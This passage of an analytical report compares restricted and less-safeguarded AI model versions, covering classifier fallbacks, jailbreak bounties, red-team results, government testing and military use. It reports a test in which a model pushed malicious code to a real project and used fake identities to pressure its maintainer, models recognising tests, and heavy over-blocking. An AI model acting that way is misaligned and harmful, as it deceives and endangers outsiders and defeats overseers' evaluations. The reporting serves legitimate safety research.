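| CyberGym (reproducing known software flaws) | 83.8% | not reported | 78.1% |
| Firefox 147 (turning crashes into working attacks) | 88.4% | not reported | 8.8% |

Terminal-Bench is the interesting row. Its tasks are ordinary technical work, but the classifiers fired in 20.9% of Fable's trials, and Opus 4.8 finished those. If Fable did as well as Mythos on the trials that no classifier interrupted, then the interrupted ones averaged *x*, where

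0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × *x* = 84.3

which gives an *x* of about 70. That is well below the 82.7% that Opus 4.8 scores when it does the whole test itself. Perhaps the flagged tasks were harder than the rest, or perhaps a model does worse when it takes over a job half finished. Either way, a fallback may cost the user more than the difference between the two models' headline scores.

Anthropic did not publish separate cyber scores for Fable because, it said, its classifiers fired so consistently that the results would be those of Opus 4.8. It also ran Fable in a mode that blocks flagged requests outright, and reports that the model made no progress on the tasks. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and counts 16 steps from triggering a flaw to taking full control. Mythos 5 completed an average of 10.44 steps in a single uninterrupted attempt. With Fable,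 the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. They took 27 turns on average, which suggests that they often react to a pattern that builds up over the work rather than to the opening request. Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in these tests.

Fable users who are handed to Opus 4.8 lose much more capability on some tasks than on others. On CyberGym, Opus 4.8 is less than six points behind. On the Firefox test, where the model must turn a crash into an attack that runs the attacker's own code, Mythos succeeds ten times as often as Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 also has its own default cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers may get less capability than its scores suggest. For security work that Fable blocks, Anthropic recommended that customers apply to use Opus 4.8 with some of those safeguards reduced.

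The 5% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much the two products differ, because it averages over all Fable users, most of whom never ask about exploits or viruses. For a penetration tester, who is paid to break into clients' systems, the relevant figure is closer to 407 in 410.

### How well the barrier holds

If the classifiers were easy to trick, anyone who knew how could use Fable as if it were Mythos. Anthropic's best-known evidence that they are hard to trick is a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for successful attacks. It produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing.

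The system card shows that most of that effort went into attacking a different model, Opus 4.8, fitted with safeguards similar to Fable's. People made about 100,000 attempts against it in the public competition, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours. Two attempts succeeded, each on a single fairly simple task. A private competition on Fable itself drew only 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. Anthropic concedes that participants could not automate their attacks through its API or rewind a conversation after a block, and serious attackers would want to do both.

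The UK AI Security Institute got further, according to its own statement in the system card. Within a few hours, its red-teamers found a way to get Fable to give single answers about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to finish a long one. The institute was still working on the attack when Fable went on sale. It warned against treating the time taken as a measure of the safeguards' strength, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

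Another outside partner, which Anthropic does not name, found that Fable complied with none of its single harmful requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. This is compatible with the other result, because the specialists who succeeded in an afternoon wrote a new jailbreak, which worked at least for short answers.

Anthropic also built an automated attacker around a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 and let it restart or rewind whenever a classifier stopped it. The attacker got Fable to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for the ordinary Opus 4.7. But Anthropic says it expects the classifiers to withstand only "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Fable's safeguards are a real barrier for most people. Getting past them might take some weeks of work for a well-staffed intelligence service, which would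 also have other ways to get the same help.

### What Mythos still will not do

Anthropic's wording suggests that Mythos keeps some safeguards, although news reports often describe it as the version without them, as Anthropic itself sometimes does. At launch, Glasswing partners got the model with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned to give biologists separate access, with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cyber safeguards still in place. Taken literally, these terms meant that a security company could not use Mythos 5 for advanced virology, and a virologist could not use it to write exploits. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, lists safety classifiers as a feature of Fable only, which Anthropic's wording does not support.

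Mythos 5 also keeps its refusal training, because that training is in the weights. Anthropic tested both products with harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas, going well beyond hacking and biology. With no system prompt, Mythos 5 responded harmlessly 97.09% of the time and Fable 5 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. A Glasswing partner who asked for help planning a violent attack would most likely get the same refusal as anyone else.

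Even within cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts uses by how much they favour the attacker. In a post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic describes four categories for Fable's classifiers:

- Prohibited uses include building ransomware, hiding from antivirus software and sabotaging power or water systems.
- High-risk dual use covers what professional testers do with a client's permission, such as writing exploits and moving from one machine to the next inside a network.
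- Low-risk dual use includes scanning systems that are already open to the public.
- Benign use includes patching, reading logs and taking malware apart to see how it works.

Fable's classifiers are meant to block everything in the first two categories and, as a precaution, they also block a large share of the third. Vetting is mainly useful for the second category, where the same request can come from a hired tester or an attacker and the text alone doesn't show which. It is less useful for the first. In an email to a customer, reproduced on a third-party site, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ransomware development stays blocked whatever the customer's status in its Cyber Verification Program. The program covered Opus and Sonnet models at the time, so the email doesn't establish what a Glasswing partner could get from Mythos.

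### The limit that users could not see

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic had also decided to "limit effectiveness" on requests about building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them or the chips they run on, without telling the user. Fable would answer these requests less well rather than hand them to another model. The system card now on Anthropic's website no longer describes this restriction in full, but the software developer Willison (2026) copied out the original passage the day after release.

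The current card confirms the substance. Its list of changes for 11 June notes that an earlier version of the card described different safeguards for AI development, and a later passage states that these "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". In early prototypes, the modification caused repeated reasoning failures, which led to apparent distress in the model. Anthropic responded by tracking signs of distress, and it reports that the version of the modification it launched did not increase them.

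Anthropic named three methods as examples. Prompt modification changes the text before the model reads it. Steering vectors are sets of numbers that the developer adds to the model's activations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often extra ones added to the model, and leaves the rest unchanged. Anthropic has not disclosed which methods it used. If it used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, then for some requests Fable and Mythos did not strictly have the same weights, contrary to the card's introduction.

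It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. AI researchers were still furious. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* collected the reactions. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile".

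Anthropic backed down within two days. Willison quotes its apology to Wired, in which it admitted making "the wrong tradeoff". He also quotes its explanation to developers that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its edges, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower and produce fewer false alarms. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. An attacker who gets no signal has a harder time learning what to avoid, but honest users get no signal either. Since that week, Fable has visibly handed flagged requests about frontier AI development to an Opus model, as it does for hacking and biology.

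Some press accounts confused the two arrangements. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that researchers had found Fable quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model. The original card ruled out rerouting, and people learned of the limit from page 13 of the card. Nobody had detected it from the model's answers, though they'd had the model for only a day.

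A hidden limit is much worse than a refusal for anyone trying to work out what developers hold back. When a model refuses, the user knows that something has stopped it, can count how often this happens and can ask what a less restricted version would have done. A hidden limit looks like a lack of ability. A researcher who tested Fable 5 on designing training systems in its first two days might have recorded a mediocre score and concluded that public models were not yet much use for AI research. Anthropic's own staff had meanwhile been using Mythos 5 for that kind of work, presumably without the limit.

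The small share of traffic affected is not very reassuring, because a benchmark on building language models might trigger such a limit on every question, even if a general benchmark almost never would. An outsider would use that specialised benchmark to judge whether AI is speeding up its own development. Lambert complained more broadly that once a developer has secretly degraded some answers, a customer who gets a bad answer can't rule out that it was degraded on purpose. Anthropic has since told users that they will see every fallback of this kind, but they have no independent way to check.

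People also disagree about whether Anthropic should limit this work at all. Anthropic says it worries that Claude would help other developers build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, suspected that competition was also a motive, and thought that was legitimate. The Batch disagreed that it was legitimate, and compared the policy to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write rival applications. Anthropic could have both motives, and outsiders can't tell from the classifier, because either motive would lead to the same one.

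### From version 5 to version 5.2

Since June, Anthropic has moved the boundary between the two products several times. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), posted on 7 August, announced a retrained classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The new classifier let through most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, but not those about virology, toxicology or molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

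Two weeks later, Anthropic began letting business customers on its Enterprise plan use Mythos 5 to scan their code through a product called Claude Security, as described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). These customers benefit from much of the model's ability but have almost none of a Glasswing partner's permissions. They receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they can't write to the model themselves, so they can't ask it to turn a flaw into an attack. Anthropic thinks most of the danger comes from direct access.

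Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, again with identical weights. The new system card describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards", which is more accurate than the June card's description of them as "lifted". Anthropic also began letting all Fable users search source code for vulnerabilities. In June it had tried to block Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, some users could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session.

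Vetted users now apply through two standing schemes, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which relaxes the biology safeguards, and the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the cyber safeguards. The cyber scheme used to have a single level of access and cover only Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic (2026) replaced this with three tiers, which also cover Mythos 5.1, and opened them to applicants on any paid plan. What a customer can do with Mythos now depends on their scheme and tier.

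Fable and Mythos remain nearly equal on unrestricted work in version 5.2, released in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks. Flagged biology requests now fall back to Opus 5, but in most Claude apps flagged cyber requests still fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did in June. Meanwhile, Mythos's score on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, rose from 61.7% in version 5.1 to 76.3% in version 5.2. The cyber classifiers flag fewer requests than in June, but the gap between the model that answers a flagged request and Mythos is probably wider than before.

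Anthropic has also relaxed the data retention rule. Fable still has a 30-day retention period by default, but eligible business customers can use version 5.2 without it while Anthropic finishes a system that runs the safety checks on data held in the customer's own infrastructure.

### How OpenAI's scheme differs

OpenAI's Daybreak programme serves the same kind of customer. George Liu, who enrolled in OpenAI's trusted access scheme and applied for Anthropic's, calls the two schemes similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. Both companies vet applicants, sort them into tiers and block fewer requests from those who pass.

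Anthropic gives approved customers the same weights as the public but with different classifiers, so Fable has any ability that Mythos has, even if its classifiers block it. OpenAI does the same with its general models, but it trains its Cyber models separately, which can add new abilities, as it did for GPT-5.4-Cyber. When a Cyber model succeeds at a task, an outsider therefore can't assume that OpenAI's public model could have done it with the restrictions off.

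GPT-5.5 and Fable also handle refusals differently. In OpenAI's published examples, the public GPT-5.5 declined to write attack code and offered a defensive tool instead. Fable passes the whole request to a weaker model that may attempt it, so the user may get a riskier answer than GPT-5.5 would give, though from a less capable model.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with trusted access still declined to run a command on a live server, so Axios was overstating when it described OpenAI as giving vetted researchers and partners "unrestricted access". There is also no useful public score for comparing the companies' restricted models. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on CyScenarioBench and Mythos 5.2 at 76.3%, but according to a note below the table, each company's score comes from its own set of tasks.

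### Complaints about over-blocking and unequal access

The day after Fable's release, a writer for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and was redirected to Opus 4.8. A day later, the same question got a normal answer. Zvi called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. US export controls then took both products offline for most of June. When Fable returned in July, it had a new classifier that stopped a bypass found by Amazon researchers. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

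Security researchers had been complaining since spring. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for interesting patterns in some new settings of Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. The tool refused because the request appeared to break the usage policy. Helton also objected that only people "hand-selected by Anthropic" could use the stronger Mythos model. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

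Anthropic does not dispute that it blocks too much. In a June statement, it cited the complaints as a sign that the safeguards were strong, but a filter can annoy honest users and still let a skilled attacker through. Its better argument is that a classifier can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so the company sets it to block many that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. This "safety margin", as Anthropic calls it, also protects against weak jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only material that was probably safe anyway. In Anthropic's view, the alternative was to keep Fable from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers.

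Some over-blocking is unavoidable when misuse is rare. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 sessions in a million involve real misuse, and that the classifiers flag all of them along with 40,000 others. The classifiers would interrupt 4.1% of sessions, in line with Anthropic's figure, and about 98% of the people interrupted would have done nothing wrong. Better classifiers can reduce the 40,000, and the August update suggests that the first biology classifier had a lot of room for quick improvement. Anthropic removed 85% of the biology fallbacks in two months, which supports both its claim that it chose speed over precision and the complaint that biologists bore the consequences.

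The complaint about unequal access is harder to answer. In June, Anthropic chose who could have Mythos 5, in consultation with the US government, and a hospital's security team or a volunteer who maintained a widely used program could not simply apply. Anthropic has responded by widening access in steps, through Claude Security, the October tiers and $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. It also argues that Glasswing was meant to give the defenders of the most important systems a head start, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable models. That justifies giving some defenders the model before any attackers, but it doesn't show that Anthropic picked the right defenders. Those outside the group had to wait until autumn for a way to get the same help, and had to protect their systems with a weaker model until then.

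## Versions without safeguards given to government testers

Government testers work with less restricted models than the public does. In the United States, NIST's announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that developers often supply "models that have reduced or removed safeguards". CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, is housed within NIST, the department's standards institute. The announcement, dated 5 May 2026, covered new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which MeriTalk dates to August 2024 and which CAISI has since renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased.

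The phrase "reduced or removed" could describe an ordinary model with one classifier switched off for a government account, or a helpful-only model with different weights. We can't tell from the figure of 40 how many tests used either kind. The figure includes assessments after release as well as before, and it may include CAISI's work on DeepSeek, whose open weights anyone can test without an agreement. Still, the statement is better evidence than most on the subject, because a government body is describing its own access. It shows that government testers were allowed to use versions the public was not, and that they got some models earlier. The unreleased models may also have differed in ability from what the public could use, since the public had no version of them.

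Evaluators from across government may take part alongside CAISI's staff, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies. Its founding members in November 2024 included the Defense Department and the National Security Agency. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

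The arrangement depends on the companies' consent. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* describes the new agreements as building on earlier voluntary ones. California Insider's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models* reports that Microsoft and a Google DeepMind executive publicly confirmed the companies' participation. The White House was then considering an executive order on testing before release, and issued one in June.

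### Why testing the public version is not enough

According to Nextgov/FCW, CAISI studies models with their safeguards off to understand their "unmitigated capabilities". A government that tested only Fable 5 on hacking, for example, would learn a lot about Anthropic's classifiers but very little about the model behind them.

Suppose that a model completes a harmful task with probability *a* when nothing stops it, and that its safeguards let an attempt through with probability *b*. A tester who has only the public version will see successes at a rate of about

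*a* × *b*

In a hypothetical case, the model can do the task every time (*a* = 1) and the safeguards miss one attempt in a hundred (*b* = 0.01). There is a 37% chance that a hundred attempts on the public version would all fail, in which case the tester might well report that the model can't do the task. With the safeguards off, a few attempts would show that it can.

Governments have reason to measure a model's capability without safeguards separately, because the share of that capability users can reach can change overnight. Someone may publish a jailbreak or steal the weights, and vetted customers already have versions that give them nearly all of that capability on some tasks. Other developers also catch up. UK AISI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. It later found a narrower gap, but warned that this did not predict whether open models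 would match the most recent jumps. A closed model's score without safeguards is therefore a rough forecast of what people may be able to download later.

Testers also need the public version, because they can't measure *b* without it. UK AISI tested the public version of Fable 5 when it attacked the model in June. Private evaluators can do much of this work too, but AISI argued early on that state-backed testers are uniquely able to bring national security information into their evaluations. A private company may be able to judge whether a model can break into a network, but it is less likely to know which networks interest a hostile state.

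### Two OpenAI models on a hardened network

UK AISI published its most striking result of this kind on 1 December 2026. It tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into without human help. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

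The new range, Zero Energy, was meant to be much harder. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for the model to find. The institute tested three OpenAI models on it with their cyber safeguards off.

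| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that GPT-5.6 Sol, in the last row of the table, also had its cyber safeguards off. It still failed every time, whereas the newer models succeeded because they were more capable, by a margin the institute had not foreseen. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

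Success was easier in this test than it would be against a real company, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The samples are also small. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Counting only the runs that finished could overstate GPT-6 Astra's success rate if the others stopped because the model was making no progress, rather than for a technical reason. The older model failed despite facing the same undefended network.

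UK AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber ability. The rating for GPT-6 Astra was based on its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Under OpenAI's definition, a model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is good evidence of the second ability but weaker evidence of the first, because it uses a simulated company rather than a real power grid or bank.

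These results are weak evidence of what a subscriber can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that its results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) warns against concluding that anyone could use the public version to break into a real company's network. Testers of GPT-6.2 Astra had slightly earlier access than the public, as well as fewer restrictions. They worked with a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within days.

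### The July 2026 incident

Testing without safeguards can also put people outside the test at risk, as it did in July 2026. UK AISI was running seven models on two cyber ranges, with the developers' cyber classifiers off and internet access on. Both settings were normal for its cyber tests at the time. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The team found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

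AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, covers 122 runs. In ten of them, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the test, and the institute counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The runs were not independent, so the shares of runs with such actions (21%, 3% and zero) are not reliable estimates of how often each model acts this way. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

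The institute found no evidence of real-world harm and stressed that no model had escaped its test environment, since the internet access was deliberate. It accepted part of the blame because it had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. It had assumed that their alignment training (meant to make a model act as intended) made such instructions unnecessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to treat the task as impossible within the rules. But the prompt can't fully explain the behavior, because the model sometimes targeted outsiders even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

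To test whether Mythos 5 acted as it did because it took the maintainer for part of the simulation, UK AISI's researchers replayed the episode with simulated responses, so that nothing could reach the real internet. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) explain that they edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. After all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

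The researchers call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning that wrongly concludes that a way of completing the task is acceptable instead of weighing the evidence. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers who use AI assistants keep such a file. Mythos 5 gave more of these bad justifications than any other model in the study, but six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people.

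Anthropic's own analysis, published on the same day in October, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected the test. Järviniemi and colleagues think this awareness may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often. If they are right, government tests will become a poorer guide to how models behave in real use, though they may remain a good guide to what models can do.

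The incident also makes it harder to separate a tester's version from a customer's. UK AISI wrote that the models were not commercially available in the configurations it tested. That distinction is clear for GPT-5.6 Sol but weaker for Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that paying customers in Project Glasswing also had Mythos 5 without Fable's cyber classifiers. UK AISI's set-up differed from theirs in other ways, notably in the hard, loosely supervised hacking task, but a customer could make those choices too.

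The risks also arise outside government. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real third-party systems during cyber evaluations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to it. They ran without their cyber safeguards, which Anthropic describes as standard for such tests.

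UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after July. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designs them. AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of the work. In the Zero Energy tests of GPT-6.2 Astra about six weeks later, the institute still tested with the model's own safeguards off.

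### Access for testing and access for operations

A tester and an operator may use the same model with the same safeguards removed, but for different purposes. The tester wants to learn what the model can do, normally tries it on simulated targets, and writes a report. The operator wants to use the model's output, such as a list of flaws in the government's own systems or a way into another party's.

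Some defensive operations have grown out of testing. Over two weeks, UK AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams used several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in the institute's own research platform. AISI reports that they found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes similar work by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which is exploring the use of frontier models to defend public bodies. AISI's work shows that a testing body can move from measuring a model to using it with little formality, at least when the target is its own network. Neither case shows that anyone used a version without safeguards for operational work, because public models often agree to check a user's own systems for mistakes.

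#### What is not public

Neither government has published terms that would settle the limits of testers' access, including whether testers ever hold a model's weights. UK AISI describes itself as a trusted partner that can disable the developers' filters, and it reports the cost of its runs as model usage. These details suggest but don't prove that the model runs on the developer's servers, with some checks switched off for the institute's account. CAISI's classified work is less likely to use this arrangement because classified networks are usually cut off from the internet. The model would have to run inside such a network, either because CAISI has a copy or because the developer has installed one that it still controls.

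It is also unclear how long the access lasts. Four days in November were enough to test GPT-6.2 Astra, but UK AISI's access can continue after a model goes on sale. Järviniemi and colleagues ran Mythos 5 and other recent models with their cyber classifiers off for the investigation that followed the July incident, well after Anthropic had launched Mythos 5. They could also read the models' full written reasoning, which developers often only summarize for customers.

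The largest gap in the public information is who else may use these versions. CAISI has said that evaluators from other agencies may take part in tests, but not whether they may run their own prompts, keep the results or continue using the model afterward. The most specific public rule comes from the July investigation and covers the records of that one incident, not access to a model. It allowed a few researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic to read the unredacted transcripts and a larger group to read redacted ones. The lawsuit over federal testing records may reveal more about the American terms.

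#### Could testing turn into operational use?

A reasonable worry is that an intelligence agency could gain access to an unrestricted model by joining the tests. The agencies CAISI invites to take part include those with the most use for such a model, and outsiders can't observe some of the work. In Britain, the NCSC, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the design of Zero Energy, though reviewing a network's design doesn't require access to the model that will attack it. A typical successful run costs $168, so cost is no obstacle either.

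An agency might learn of useful software flaws without using the model itself. A realistic test network has to run real software, and a model searching for its own way in may find a flaw that also exists in thousands of other networks. Whatever the purpose of the test, the tester then has knowledge of operational value, and somebody must decide whether to tell the software's maker about the flaw or keep it secret. Rules about who may log in to the model would not cover this.

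The law gives the testers less freedom to hack than it gives some other government agencies. CAISI belongs to a standards institute and has no authority to break into anyone's systems, and a member of UK AISI's staff who did so would commit a crime under the Computer Misuse Act. But the main American hacking law exempts the lawfully authorised work of intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and a British intelligence agency can hack a target if it has a warrant. These laws limit whom an agency may attack and on whose authority, but generally not which model it may use, so any limit on the model would have to come from the developer's agreement with the government.

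The practical limits are probably stronger. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. The paper presents this as a weakness, and it is one for a body that wants to inspect every important model. But it also offers some protection here, because a developer that found its test model in an intelligence operation could refuse to supply the next one. That threat works only if the developer can find out about such use. It can watch for unusual activity on its own servers, but it may see nothing of a copy on a classified network.

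An agency that wants a model for operations can also get one more easily by buying it. A contract can specify what the agency may do and require the seller to keep the model running and provide support when it breaks. A borrowed test account offers none of this. Diverting test access therefore seems possible but usually unattractive. It would be most tempting when an agency wanted a particular model and the developer refused to sell it on the agency's terms.

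## Versions used by military and intelligence agencies

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models that it offers only to US national security customers working in classified environments. Some agencies were already using the models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* cites confirmation from a person familiar with the product that the models can run in top-secret environments.

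Anthropic wrote that its Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Read narrowly, this means that ordinary Claude models sometimes decline to work on documents marked classified, perhaps because they look like leaks, and that Anthropic reduced this tendency in Claude Gov. Analysts who regularly handle such documents would need that change. The phrase doesn't imply that Claude Gov will answer any request, as a helpful-only model is meant to.

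Anthropic also advertised better command of languages that matter to national security and better interpretation of cybersecurity data. Gains like these usually take further training, so Claude Gov probably has different weights from the public Claude and differs slightly in ability as well as in what it is allowed to do. But a good system prompt and a library of reference documents could produce some of the same gains, and Anthropic has not described its method. A "Gov" label doesn't necessarily mean different weights. FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers* mentions ChatGPT Gov as a competing product, but that was mainly a way for agencies to run OpenAI's ordinary models in their own cloud accounts.

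Anthropic also said the models "underwent the same rigorous safety testing" as other Claude models. The same tests can produce different results for different models, and in the announcement Anthropic didn't give the results or explain what it would count as a failure in a model it had deliberately made more permissive.

The fullest public description of Claude Gov is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where Judge Rita Lin set out facts that neither Anthropic nor the government disputed. Claude Gov has only a weak form of the commercial Claude's safeguards, which monitor use and can intervene. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy is also looser, and by January 2026 it allowed the military to use Claude for analysing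 foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without human control.

Lin's order has much less on Claude Gov's training, which matters most for judging whether the model is close to helpful-only. The order establishes that Claude Gov runs without classifiers that can stop it, but not how often the model itself refuses requests.

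### Contract terms and training

A usage policy binds the customer and not the model, so a company can loosen the policy and still have a model that refuses.

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases resemble questions about biological weapons. The CDC had a legitimate purpose, but a waiver in its contract would not have made the model answer. Anthropic had to work with the companies supplying the model to fix the problem.

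Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, but according to the District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had no technical way to enforce this and could not see how the military used its model. If an analyst had asked Claude Gov to sort through Americans' location records, only its training could have stopped the model from complying. Even the training might have failed, because a model usually can't check whose records it has been given.

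The permission for offensive cyber operations would have been of little use if the model had refused to write exploits, as public versions of Claude often do. The permission therefore suggests that Anthropic also loosened the model's restrictions on hacking. This inference is fairly good, but the court's account of Claude Gov does not confirm it.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording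 on lawful uses into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still be an abuse. Better models would strengthen this objection. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause, an objection that would weaken as models improved.

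The department answered that elected leaders and their appointees, not a supplier, decide how the military uses its tools within the law. Thayer (2026) defended this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump. He wrote that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, similarly said in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that the military needs "full access" to any Anthropic model in its sensitive systems.

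The department also had specific grievances. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander would understandably not want to call a supplier during a battle. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop any operation, and Amodei had told the department that he had no objection to that one.

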